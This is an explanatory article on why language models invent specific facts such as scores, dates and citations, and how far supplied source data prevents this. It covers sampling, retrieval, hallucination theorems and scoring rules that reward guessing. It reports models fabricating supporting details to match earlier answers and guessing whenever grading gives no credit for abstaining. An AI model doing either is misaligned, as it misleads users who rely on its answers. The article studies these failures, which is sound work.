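# Why language models invent specific facts, and how far source data prevents it

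## How a language model writes a number, and what grounding means

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to answer questions, summarise documents and draft reports. Much of their output consists of specifics, which are checkable details like numbers, names, dates, quotations and the order of events. Whether a specific is true depends on a record, such as a match log, a patient file or a court judgment. A model can produce a specific without a record, and the sentence will read just as well. Researchers call the result a hallucination, a plausible statement that is false or that the model's source does not support. The usual remedy is grounding, which means supplying the record with the request and requiring the output to follow it.

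### Choosing the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it returns a probability for each token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where "all" has a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. A program then picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. If it picks "all", it adds "all" to the text and runs the model again on the longer string, where "the" has a probability of .77. This repeats until the model produces a special token that ends the response, and no step checks the text against the world. The text the model reads at a given step, including the question, any documents and its own output so far, is called the context.

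Models generate numbers in the same loop, but they split them into tokens differently. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight models have a single token for every number of up to three digits. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports token counts for two Claude models that fit a three-digit grouping. A score of 118 may therefore take three choices or one. The digit-by-digit case is easier to follow, and the outcome is the same.

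Suppose a match report begins "The Lakers won 1__-1__" and the context holds no log of the match. The probabilities then reflect what basketball scores usually look like in the text the model learned from. Winning teams in the NBA mostly score between 100 and 130, so 0, 1 and 2 share nearly all the probability for the first blank and 9 gets almost none. Suppose the model draws 1, and then draws 8 for the last digit, where all ten digits are about equally likely. The losing score is more constrained because the context now contains "won" and "118", so it has to be lower, though usually not by much, as 109 would be.

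"The Lakers won 118-109" is a plausible sentence, and it would also be plausible with 112-104 or 121-115. Some thirty winning totals, each with a dozen or so plausible margins, give several hundred possible sentences, only one of which is true of a particular game. A model whose probabilities exactly matched the real distribution of basketball scores would still get that game's score wrong nearly every time. Always choosing the most probable token would not help, because it would produce the most typical score regardless of what happened in the game.

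When the context includes the log, with a line reading "Final: Lakers 107, Celtics 103", the network performs the same calculation on different text. Its training data contains many passages that repeat a number from a few lines earlier, such as news stories that repeat a figure from the headline, so repeating the score is now by far the most probable continuation. After "The Lakers won 1", almost all the probability goes to 0 and then 7. The model could still write a different number, because nothing forces it to copy the log.

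### Why invented events hang together

A full match report contains dozens of specifics, and invented ones are often consistent with each other because each detail joins the context once the model has produced it and shifts the probabilities for the next. After "118-109", the model is more likely to describe a late fourth-quarter run than a winning shot at the buzzer. If the text has put the Lakers behind at half-time, a comeback becomes probable. In a human account, this consistency suggests that somebody watched the game, but here it comes only from conditioning on the earlier text.

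Zhang, Press and colleagues observed the effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They put 1,500 yes/no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4, choosing questions for which a wrong answer would need a false detail to support it. Asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 answered no and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. Both models answered yes or no in the first token more than 95% of the time. Asked about the false detail alone in a new session, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false details and ChatGPT rejected 67%. The researchers infer that the models produced those details to agree with their opening answers, rather than because they lacked the knowledge.

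The inference is fair, with some reservations. The answer that exposed the error was always "no", so a model that leaned towards "no" would also have done well on the check. These 2023 models could not settle the questions in a single step, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the errors.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, later measured the same chaining in ordinary long answers, again with no source supplied, by checking whether evidence supported each claim. In Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was, and this ratio rose with model size. Errors also cluster on obscure topics, which could produce such a ratio without chaining, so Chakrabarti looked only at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims.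 Chakrabarti then adjusted the choice of tokens between two claims, using a stronger model as a guide, which prevented 21 to 60% of the follow-on inventions. The model's uncertainty, measured by how widely its probabilities were spread, jumped at the first invented claim and halved within a token, after which the text was as easy to predict as any other.

On one of Chakrabarti's test sets, the share of supported claims rose from 37% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% in the largest. The bigger models invented less overall, but their inventions were more likely to come one after another. Chakrabarti's headline, that bigger models are less reliable, overstates these results.

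### Where the probabilities come from

Developers set the probabilities in two phases. In pretraining, they have the model predict each token in a vast amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its weights (the numbers inside the network) to make the right token more probable next time. One Llama model has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The model picks up facts as a by-product, since predicting the end of "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" requires its weights to encode the name Virginia Woolf. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on example instructions with good responses, on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one, and on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a pair from a public dataset in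 which the question is "What is malaria?". The preferred response quotes a definition, and the rejected one is "I don't know what malaria is." Training the model to prefer an answer is sensible for malaria, but it would be a bad lesson for a question about last night's score, which the model can't have learned in training.

A model's parametric memory is what it can reproduce from its weights alone. Jurafsky and Martin list three problems with relying on it: the answers are often wrong, the weights contain nothing from private files such as medical records, and they contain nothing from after the training date. The context has none of these limits, but it lasts only as long as the conversation.

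A model's parametric memory and its context can disagree, and the output may then follow either. *MillStone* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment with a bank of 533,000 claims and matching evidence, in which models were highly receptive to evidence in the context but favoured evidence that agreed with their memory. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026), Lou, Hu and colleagues moved models from memory towards context by shifting their internal activity along a single direction.

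### Faithful or factual

Faithfulness is agreement with the supplied source, whether or not the source is right, while factuality is agreement with the world. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) illustrates the difference with a context that contains the sentence "Google was founded in 2001". Google was founded in 1998, so an answer of 2001 is faithful but false, and the correct answer is unfaithful.

Researchers disagree about which of these counts as a hallucination. Jurafsky and Martin define the word by the facts of the world, so for them the answer of 1998 is not a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, defines it by whether the model's training data or input supports the answer, so 1998 would count as one. Under that definition, a model with data up to September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names the Tokyo games as the latest Summer Olympics,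 because the answer agrees with its training data, though it is now out of date. Two studies can therefore report different hallucination rates for the same answers even if both count correctly.

A model can also abstain from supplying the detail, either by saying "I don't know" or by leaving it out, as in "The Lakers won" with no score. Bang and colleagues tested models on things that do not exist, and illustrate the problem with a made-up Hong Kong bookshop, Storyhouse, which a model describes as well known for its collection of novels. Abstaining would have been the right response there. But abstention only prevents inventions and adds no knowledge. A model that abstained on everything would be useless, even though it would never hallucinate.

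### Retrieval and structured data

Someone has to get the record into the context. A user can paste it in, or a search step can find it, and the second arrangement is retrieval-augmented generation, "retrieval" for short. Jurafsky and Martin give the basic procedure:

1. A search program takes the question q and returns the most relevant passages, R(q), from a collection of documents.
2. A second program builds a prompt from those passages, an instruction such as "Based on these texts, answer this question", and the question itself.
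3. The language model generates an answer from that prompt.

The probability of an answer made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ is then

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ p(xᵢ | R(q); instruction; q; x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

This is the same token-by-token loop with more text to the right of the bar. The passages change the probabilities, usually by a lot, but no term in the product requires the answer to agree with them. The tokens already written are also there, so an early error can still affect what follows. The search step ranks passages by their similarity to the question, measured by shared words or by numerical representations of meaning. It doesn't check whether they are true, and a report on last season's meeting between the same two teams will look very similar.

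The record may also come as structured data, with facts in labelled fields rather than in sentences. Computers answered questions from such data long before language models existed. BASEBALL, a program from 1961, stored each game as a set of fields: month July, day 7, place Boston, Red Sox 5, Yankees 3. It turned the question "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7" into the same pattern with the place left blank, and looked for a match. Such a lookup returns what the matching row holds, or nothing if no row matches. A language model given the row in its context receives it as more tokens. The labels make it clearer which number belongs to which team, but the model still generates its answer through the loop, which can produce a score even when the row is missing.

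### Three ways a specific goes wrong

The record can be missing from the context. This happens when the model writes the Lakers sentence with no log, and also when a retrieval system fetches last season's report, because the context then contains related text but not the right record. Finding the record or abstaining can help.

A language model can misread a record even when the record is in its prompt. It may take the score from the wrong row, credit one player with another's points, or put the third-quarter run in the fourth. It may also replace an unusual value with a more common one. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) describes how language models favor probable sequences of tokens when the correct answer is improbable, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) presents a formal model in which frequencies in the pretraining data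 outweigh the evidence in the prompt. If that is right, a language model is more likely to copy an ordinary score correctly than a very unusual one. Anyone who compares the output with the record will catch a misreading.

The record itself can also be wrong. If a scorer types 170 instead of 107, a faithful summary reports a 67-point win. Grounding works because the model follows the data it is given, so it also repeats mistakes in that data. Checking the summary against the record won't reveal the error, because the two agree, so only a second source can expose it.

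A context that holds two contradictory documents falls between the last two cases. At least one document is usually wrong, but a careful reader would notice and mention the conflict. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on 5,781 such cases and found that all of them fell short and consistently favoured whichever evidence came first. The earlier experiment that *MillStone* summarises found that larger models favoured the evidence that came last. Which position is favoured seems to depend on the models and the task.

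### Kinds of evidence

Researchers study this with three methods, each of which covers only part of it. Under certain assumptions, mathematical theory can establish how much error follows from the way developers train and score models. It relies on quantities such as the singleton rate (the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once) and calibration (how closely the probabilities a model gives to statements match how often they are true). Training experiments can show whether a suspected cause makes a model invent facts, because researchers control which facts appear in the training data and how often. Researchers also examine a model's internals to find where in the network copying a number begins to differ from guessing one.

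The direct way to test whether the record helps is to ask the same model the same questions with and without it. Controlled summarisation experiments, such as those on basketball box scores, give the model the whole record and so isolate misreading. Benchmarks compare many models on one task, using their designers' definition of hallucination. Audits and incident reports come from systems in use, where any of the three failures can occur, including wrong records, and it is often hard to tell afterwards which one did.

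## Theory: why prediction and scoring lead to invented details

A language model with no record of a basketball game will usually get the score wrong, even if its probabilities match those of real scores exactly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech turned this kind of observation into a theorem in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026). They argue mathematically that a model pretrained on error-free text will still make errors, and that the training data sets a lower bound on how many. They also argue that most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who choose models by their test scores end up favouring models that guess.

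Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved the original theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for models that generate text without a prompt and never abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) added prompts, abstention and the argument about scoring in the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The *Nature* version keeps the preprint's bounds, including the constants, and adds an experiment on four models. In all three papers, "hallucination" means a plausible falsehood, so the theory concerns factuality.

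### From generating statements to judging them

In pretraining, a model learns how likely each statement is from text that doesn't label statements as true or false. The theorem connects these probabilities to the task of telling valid statements from errors, since anyone who has the probabilities can use them to classify statements as one or the other. If every method of classifying statements from these probabilities does badly on some kind of fact, the model must also generate errors about it.

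The theory starts with a finite set of plausible statements, divided into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E, which contain |V| and |E| statements respectively. The training text follows a probability distribution p that gives errors zero probability. The trained model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to statements in E.

The judging task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid, is a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from p and half are errors drawn at random. The model "accepts" a statement x if p̂(x) is above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. Write err_iiv for the share of test items that this rule gets wrong. Then, for any model whatsoever,

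err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If T is the set of statements above the threshold, δ is the difference between how often the model generates something in T and how often real text contains something in T, or |p̂(T) − p(T)|.

The proof covers the two ways the rule can fail. First, it may accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates an accepted error with a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice as much. Second, the rule may reject valid statements. Suppose the rejected statements make up a share b of real text, and so b/2 of the test. A model with δ near zero must then also put about b of its own output below the threshold. Valid statements can make up only a little of that output, because there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

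A single birthday shows how tight the inequality can be. Suppose the training sample omits a person's birthday, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. No date reaches the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects them all, including the true one, and gets half of the test wrong. With one valid statement, 364 false ones and δ at zero, the error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

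The errors the theorem describes come from fitting a distribution to a limited sample. The proof does not refer to neural networks or to producing text one token at a time. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues point out that any distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities, and that people also speak one word at a time. The snowballing experiments showed that an early token can commit a model to a false detail, but this is an additional source of error.

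### Why pretraining favours calibration

The inequality is only useful if δ is small. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. The theorem's condition is weaker, since it compares the model with real text at a single threshold. A model can meet it without distinguishing true statements from false ones, because δ is zero if the model gives every statement the same probability.

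Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because of the loss it minimises, called cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training distribution. Multiply the model's probabilities for all statements in T by a factor s, then rescale so that everything sums to 1 again. The loss changes by

−p(T) log s + log(1 + (s − 1) p̂(T))

At s = 1 the slope of this expression is p̂(T) − p(T), and its absolute value is δ. If statements in T make up 40% of real text but only 30% of the model's output, a slightly larger s lowers the loss, so the model has not reached a minimum. Training stops making this adjustment when the two shares are equal. The argument assumes that the network is flexible enough to make it, which is a modest requirement for a model with billions of weights.

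OpenAI published calibration charts for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, which both earlier papers reprint. The model's probabilities matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning, but matched much less well afterwards. Kalai and Vempala caution that their theorem needs calibration over free statements rather than over four answer options, so the charts support the assumption only indirectly.

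The bound allows some models that never err, because their δ is large. A model that repeats a random training example makes no mistakes if the training text has none. But it never generates valid statements missing from that text, so it puts too much probability on the ones it has seen. A lookup table with a calculator attached, which answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise outputs "I don't know", doesn't err either. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues use this example to argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. Post-training can usefully break calibration by making a model abstain far more often than its training text does. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), also lists the inevitability of hallucinations as a common misconception.

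Breaking calibration does not by itself prevent errors, though. A model that always gives 1 January for an unknown birthday has a δ of 1, so the theorem no longer implies that it must make errors, but its answer is still wrong unless the person was born on that day. The 2024 paper's title, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", correctly limits the claim to calibrated models.

### Facts that follow no pattern

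To get a number from the inequality, we need to know the minimum error rate on the judging test, which depends on the kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala separate systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, from arbitrary ones, such as Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model can work out systematic facts once it has learned the rule, but it couldn't work out Wilkins's lunch even from a record of every other lunch in town. Match scores, dosages and dates of birth are mostly arbitrary.

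In the *Nature* paper's model of arbitrary facts, each prompt c, such as "When was this person born?", occurs with a fixed probability μ(c). Each prompt has a set of possible answers, from which one correct answer, a_c, is drawn uniformly at random, independently for each prompt. In the training text, the response to c is the correct answer with probability α_c and an abstention otherwise. The valid responses are therefore a_c and "I don't know", and the errors, E_c, are all the other answers, of which there are 364 for a birthday.

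If a prompt never appears with its answer in training, the model has learned nothing about a_c. How often new prompts will be of this kind can't be counted directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. Suppose one example is removed at random from the training data and treated as new. The remaining data lacks that item if, and only if, it appeared exactly once. The share of such examples therefore approximates the chance that the next example will be absent from the training data.

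Applied to facts, this share is the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of prompts that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by the number of training examples, N. If a sample of ten sentences gives Einstein's birthday eight times and two other people's once each, the singleton rate is 2/10, not 2/3, because the denominator counts examples rather than people. The error rate in the theorem is also weighted by how often each question comes up.

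The bound for arbitrary facts is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any prompt, and ln is the natural logarithm. The bound applies to every learning algorithm and holds with at least 99% probability over the random choice of answers and training examples.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives the proof in its supplement. The main step is to treat the answers the model never saw as if they were drawn after training, which is allowed because the trained model cannot depend on them. Whatever the model accepts or rejects, it will then get half of the Is-It-Valid items on an unseen prompt wrong on average. The bound doubles this rate, so essentially the whole share of unseen prompts turns into errors. The remaining terms are allowances. The 2 comes from the two valid responses to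 each prompt, the answer and the abstention. The term containing 35 allows for an unlucky sample, and 35 is 6 ln 300 rounded up, which comes from requiring 99% confidence.

A matching result runs in the other direction. Some calibrated model achieves

err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

where max|E_c| is the largest number of wrong answers for any prompt. The construction is simple: memorise every answer in the training data, and on an unseen prompt abstain exactly as often as the training text would and otherwise pick an answer at random. This also shows why putting more abstentions into the training text would not solve the problem. Sentences like "I don't know when she was born" reflect what their writers did not know. A calibrated model reproduces them at the writers' rate, whether or not it has the answer itself.

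### The birthday bound in numbers

Suppose 20% of training examples about birthdays are singletons. The papers use this figure as an illustration, and it is not a measurement. With 100 million examples, the allowance for wrong answers is 2/364, or 0.5 percentage points. The sampling term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 1.5 points. The bound comes to

20% − 0.5% − 1.5% = 18%

minus whatever δ is. The result in the other direction gives a calibrated model with an error rate of at most 20.1%. For a well-calibrated base model, then, the theorem fixes the lowest achievable error rate to within about two points.

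With 1,000 examples, the sampling term is 76.4/31.6, or 242%. If the singleton rate is 20%, the bound is an error rate of at least minus 222%, which every model satisfies. At that singleton rate, the bound rises above zero only at around 330,000 examples. This matters little for models that train on trillions of tokens, but a researcher who tests the theorem on a small synthetic dataset can't use its constants to predict the error rate.

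The 2024 theorem gives no useful lower bound on errors in this example. At the same 99% confidence, it subtracts 300 × |facts|/|falsehoods| from the singleton rate to allow for the ratio of true to false statements. With one true date and 364 false ones, that allowance is 82%, which is more than the singleton rate itself. Kalai and Vempala were considering cases such as citations or what someone ate for lunch, where false combinations vastly outnumber true ones. The newer proof replaces the 300 with a 2, which makes the bound useful for birthdays.

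Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural collections the singleton rate, the share of items that appear exactly once, stays constant however large the collection grows. They also note that developers remove duplicates from their training data, which would raise the rate. Minutes of public meetings and short obituaries are plausible sources of facts that appear only once. If the rate stays constant, more data of the same kind adds facts to the model's memory without reducing the share of questions it has to guess. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), which applies the framework to scientific discovery, cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which hallucination rose with the novelty of the training set, as the theorem predicts.

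### Errors about well-documented facts

Country capitals appear many times in training data, so their singleton rate is about zero and the bound sets no meaningful minimum error rate. Models do rarely get them wrong. Citations fit the theory less well. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, yet few papers should be singletons, because authors list their papers on web pages and in CVs, and other authors cite them.

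Kalai and colleagues reply that the theorem gives a minimum error rate and that errors can also have other causes. The inequality between generating and judging still applies, and a model can do badly on the judging test because it is a poor fit for the task. Their example is a trigram model, a type used in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the previous two. Suppose it is given "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" equally often, with "her mind" and "his mind" as the possible endings. Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must treat them alike and will be wrong at least half of the time.

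Current models have a milder version of this defect. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. Models from Meta and Anthropic did about as badly, with answers as high as 7. The network receives the word as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled out the word first and correctly counted one D.

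These examples are only loosely related to the invented citations, since nobody has shown exactly what goes wrong when a model invents a reference. The term "a poor model" labels the failure more than it explains it. The preprint also lists other possible causes, including mistakes in the training text, questions unlike anything in training, and problems that no computer can solve quickly, such as decrypting a message.

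### What changes when the prompt contains the record

The bound for arbitrary facts does not apply when the prompt contains the record. Kalai and colleagues don't state this as a theorem, but it follows from their definitions. The proof requires the correct answer to be independent of the prompt. "What was the score of last night's Lakers game?" meets this condition because the question contains no information about the score. A prompt that includes the match log also includes the answer, which the model can find by copying the number after the team's name. This rule is the same for every game, so a model can learn it from other games, as it learns spelling.

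The singleton rate shows why this assumption matters. Nearly every prompt that contains a match log is unique, so if training consisted of such prompts, the singleton rate would be close to 100%. Someone who applied the formula without checking its conditions would then expect almost every grounded answer to be false.

Kalai and Vempala had already distinguished hallucinations that contradict a supplied document from errors about the world. They write that there is "no clear statistical argument" for the first kind, since one could check each output against the document and discard any that contradict it. They also cite OpenAI's report that GPT-4 improved more on the first kind than on the second.

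The absence of a lower bound on errors does not guarantee that a model will make none. The general inequality still holds when the record is in the prompt, so a model that has difficulty judging whether a statement agrees with the record will also make errors when it generates text. That judgment is trivial for an ideal reader but may not be for a particular network. The trigram model and the model that miscounted Ds both failed even though the prompt held everything needed for the right answer. With the record in the prompt, the question is how well the model reads rather than what it could have learned, and the theory makes no numerical prediction about how well it reads.

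The argument also applies only when the prompt contains the right record. If a search returns last season's match report instead, the score of the match in question is again close to independent of everything in the prompt. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues note that search reduces hallucinations, but that when a search finds no answer, the usual way of grading models still rewards a guess.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guesses

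Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer, a blank or "I don't know". A guess then never scores lower than an abstention, and it scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right. In OpenAI's example, a model that guesses 10 September for someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and over thousands of questions a model that guesses outscores one that admits uncertainty. The best guess has a higher expected score than abstaining whatever the model believes, even if it has a search engine.

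A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let w be the probability that the model's answer is right, and let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. The expected score of answering is

w − (1 − w) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when w is greater than t. A penalty of 1 point makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which is a slip.) Under a 1-point penalty, the birthday guess has an expected score of −0.99.

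The SAT used to penalise wrong answers, and engineers have studied the trade-off between errors and refusals since at least 1970. The proposal's new element is to tell the model about the penalty. Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if the prompt states how errors and abstentions count, for example that a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one −1. Without that information, they argue, no single model can be best, because the right confidence threshold for answering depends on the use. An invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. If the prompt states the threshold, one model can do well across different uses by guessing only when the scoring favours it.

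To show that scoring matters in practice, the researchers reviewed ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale that could well rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing some hallucinations.

The mathematics is beyond dispute, but the causal claim that benchmark scores shape models is weaker. The researchers argue that developers use these scores throughout development to choose data, architectures and training methods. That is plausible, but they do not test it, and one of their own examples is evidence against it. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and left the rest unanswered. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI released the newer model despite its lower accuracy, so the pressure from accuracy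 scores can be resisted.

The same two models best illustrate why a test's wording matters. When the prompt said that only correct answers would count and that the model should make its best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, while its errors rose to 76.7%. It got about one in eleven of the newly answered questions right. So it had mostly been right to abstain, but a ranking by accuracy alone had penalized it for doing so.

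### The experiment with stated penalties

The main experiment tests whether a developer who looks only at scores would adopt a basic technique that reduces hallucinations. A model answers the question twice, independently, and compares the answers. If they agree, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. In February 2026 the researchers tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, first with the plain questions and then with the scoring rule added to each question.

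The table shows the average score per question. A correct answer scores 1 and an abstention scores 0. A wrong answer scores 0 in the "no penalty" columns and −1 in the others.

| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| with double-check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
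| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| with double-check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| with double-check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| with double-check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the double-check lowered for every model. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers. The double-check cut that share from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. A developer who cared about accuracy would still reject it. In the two columns where the prompt stated the rule, the double-check improved every model's score, as it did at penalties of 3 and 9.

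Stating the rule helped even without the double-check. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt included the penalty for a mistake. Current models can therefore adjust how readily they answer, but they don't adjust far enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the double-check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were right, although answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 75%.

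In the third column, the stated penalty was zero, so abstaining made no sense, and the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. The gain of one or two points there comes from having two attempts, not from abstaining. An experiment on one set of short questions also can't show that developers would train their models differently if leaderboards changed. And, as Kalai and colleagues concede, people rarely attach a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something, so a model that behaves well under stated penalties still has to infer the stakes.

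### Errors without calibration

The original theorem leaves open whether a model could avoid hallucinating by being badly calibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, conclude that it could not unless it also stopped producing anything new. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it generates a statement absent from its training data. In the framework of the 2024 paper, the training data contain only facts, so every hallucination is an innovation. Das and Srivastava prove that nearly every innovation is also a hallucination.

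Their proof uses two of the original assumptions: that at most K statements are facts, a tiny number compared with the unseen statements, and that the training data give no hint as to which unseen statements are true. Write |U| for the number of unseen statements. Then any given one of them is a fact with a probability of at most K/|U|. A model that spreads its new output over many statements will mostly hit falsehoods, because nearly all of them are false. A model that concentrates on one new statement has almost certainly picked a false one. For any δ′ larger than K/|U|, and with a probability of at least 1 − δ′,

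hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δ′|U|))

For facts like birthdays, where K/|U| is about 1/364, the formula gives 90% confidence that at least 97% of a model's new statements are false.

Calibration is now one of several conditions that lead to the same result. A calibrated model has to give some probability to the facts it missed, and because it cannot distinguish them from falsehoods, it has to innovate. Das and Srivastava's bound also does not depend on the size of the training corpus. Under the weaker of two sets of assumptions in the 2024 paper, the bound fades as the training data grow, which left open the possibility that a large enough corpus would end hallucination. However, converting the new result back into the share of facts missing from training weakens it by a factor of K + 1, which is enormous for any realistic number of facts. The new theorem is therefore more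 useful for showing that hallucination must occur than for predicting how much.

Innovation is a poor sign of hallucination when these assumptions don't hold. Almost every sentence in a summary of last night's match is absent from the training text, but they can all be true if the match log is in the model's context. A correct sum can also be new. Such cases break the assumption that nothing distinguishes true unseen statements from false ones. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that feedback on truth could reduce hallucination without stopping innovation.

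Their experiment doesn't settle the matter either. They trained simple models, which predict each word from the previous one to six words, on 2,350 customer reviews. They then labelled about 900 of the generated texts by hand as reviews or not, and asked four language models the same question. The innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate, but the labels show only whether a text reads like a review, not whether its claims are true.

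### Errors from limited storage

The results so far all depend on some facts being missing from the model's training data. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, instead assume a closed world, where the model has seen every fact during training and anything it has not seen counts as false. A model with unlimited memory would then make no mistakes. They study what happens when the model's memory is too small.

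One might expect such a model to forget some facts, or to become unsure about all of them. Guo and Li prove that neither is the best use of limited space. They treat the model as a device that receives a statement and returns a confidence between 0 and 1, and they penalise it with the standard logarithmic loss. When facts are very rare among plausible statements, the optimal device gives every fact the same high confidence. It gives most false statements a confidence of zero, and the remaining share, q, exactly the same high confidence as the facts. The memory this takes is

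log₂(1/q) bits per fact

Each further bit per fact halves q, the share of false statements that pass as facts. With 10 bits per fact, q is about one in a thousand, so among ten trillion possible ID numbers, about ten billion false ones would pass. No confidence threshold can remove these errors without also removing the facts, because both have the same score.

This happens because there are far fewer facts than falsehoods. Storing a rough fingerprint of each fact takes little memory, but many false statements will match some fingerprint by accident. Bloom filters, which programmers have used since 1970 to test whether an item is in a large set, make the same kind of mistake. They never miss an item that is in the set, but they sometimes report one that isn't. Guo and Li show that a filter that sometimes misses items but never accepts a false one would need memory that grows without limit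 as the number of possible statements increases.

Guo and Li tested the prediction by training tiny networks, with 8,767 to 33,085 weights, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The networks gave a visible share of strings outside the set as much confidence as strings inside it. The match was imperfect, because the scores spread out instead of gathering at two points when training gave little weight to recognising the true strings. In the version they analysed most closely, the networks needed about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, an ordinary language model, on 10,000 invented ID numbers or real book numbers. Over twelve runs, it came within 14 to 22% of the minimum. Pretraining made it learn faster but did not noticeably improve the trade-off.

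These networks had an easier task than a chatbot because they received labelled examples of false strings, which pretraining does not provide, and only had to recognise facts, not write them. Nobody knows how much of a large model's capacity is used to store dates and citations. Still, the result explains invented references better than the singleton rate does. Even when a paper appears many times in the training data, the weights can store too little about it to distinguish its title from a plausible but non-existent one.

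It also qualifies the claim that models can simply abstain. OpenAI argues that recognising its limits can be easy for a small model, which can decline a question in Māori if it has learned none of the language. Recognising a whole language as unfamiliar takes very little memory. But recognising that an author's third paper was in the training data and a fourth was not takes memory for each paper, and there a cautious model will also reject things it has learned. A similar loss occurred in the SimpleQA experiment, where the double-check removed about two thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's errors but also reduced its correct answers from 71% to 61%.

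Guo and Li see retrieval as a way around the limit, because facts in an outside database don't have to fit into the weights. The model then has to find the right line in its context and copy it, and none of these theorems quantifies how often it fails to do this.

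## Experiments that train models on known facts

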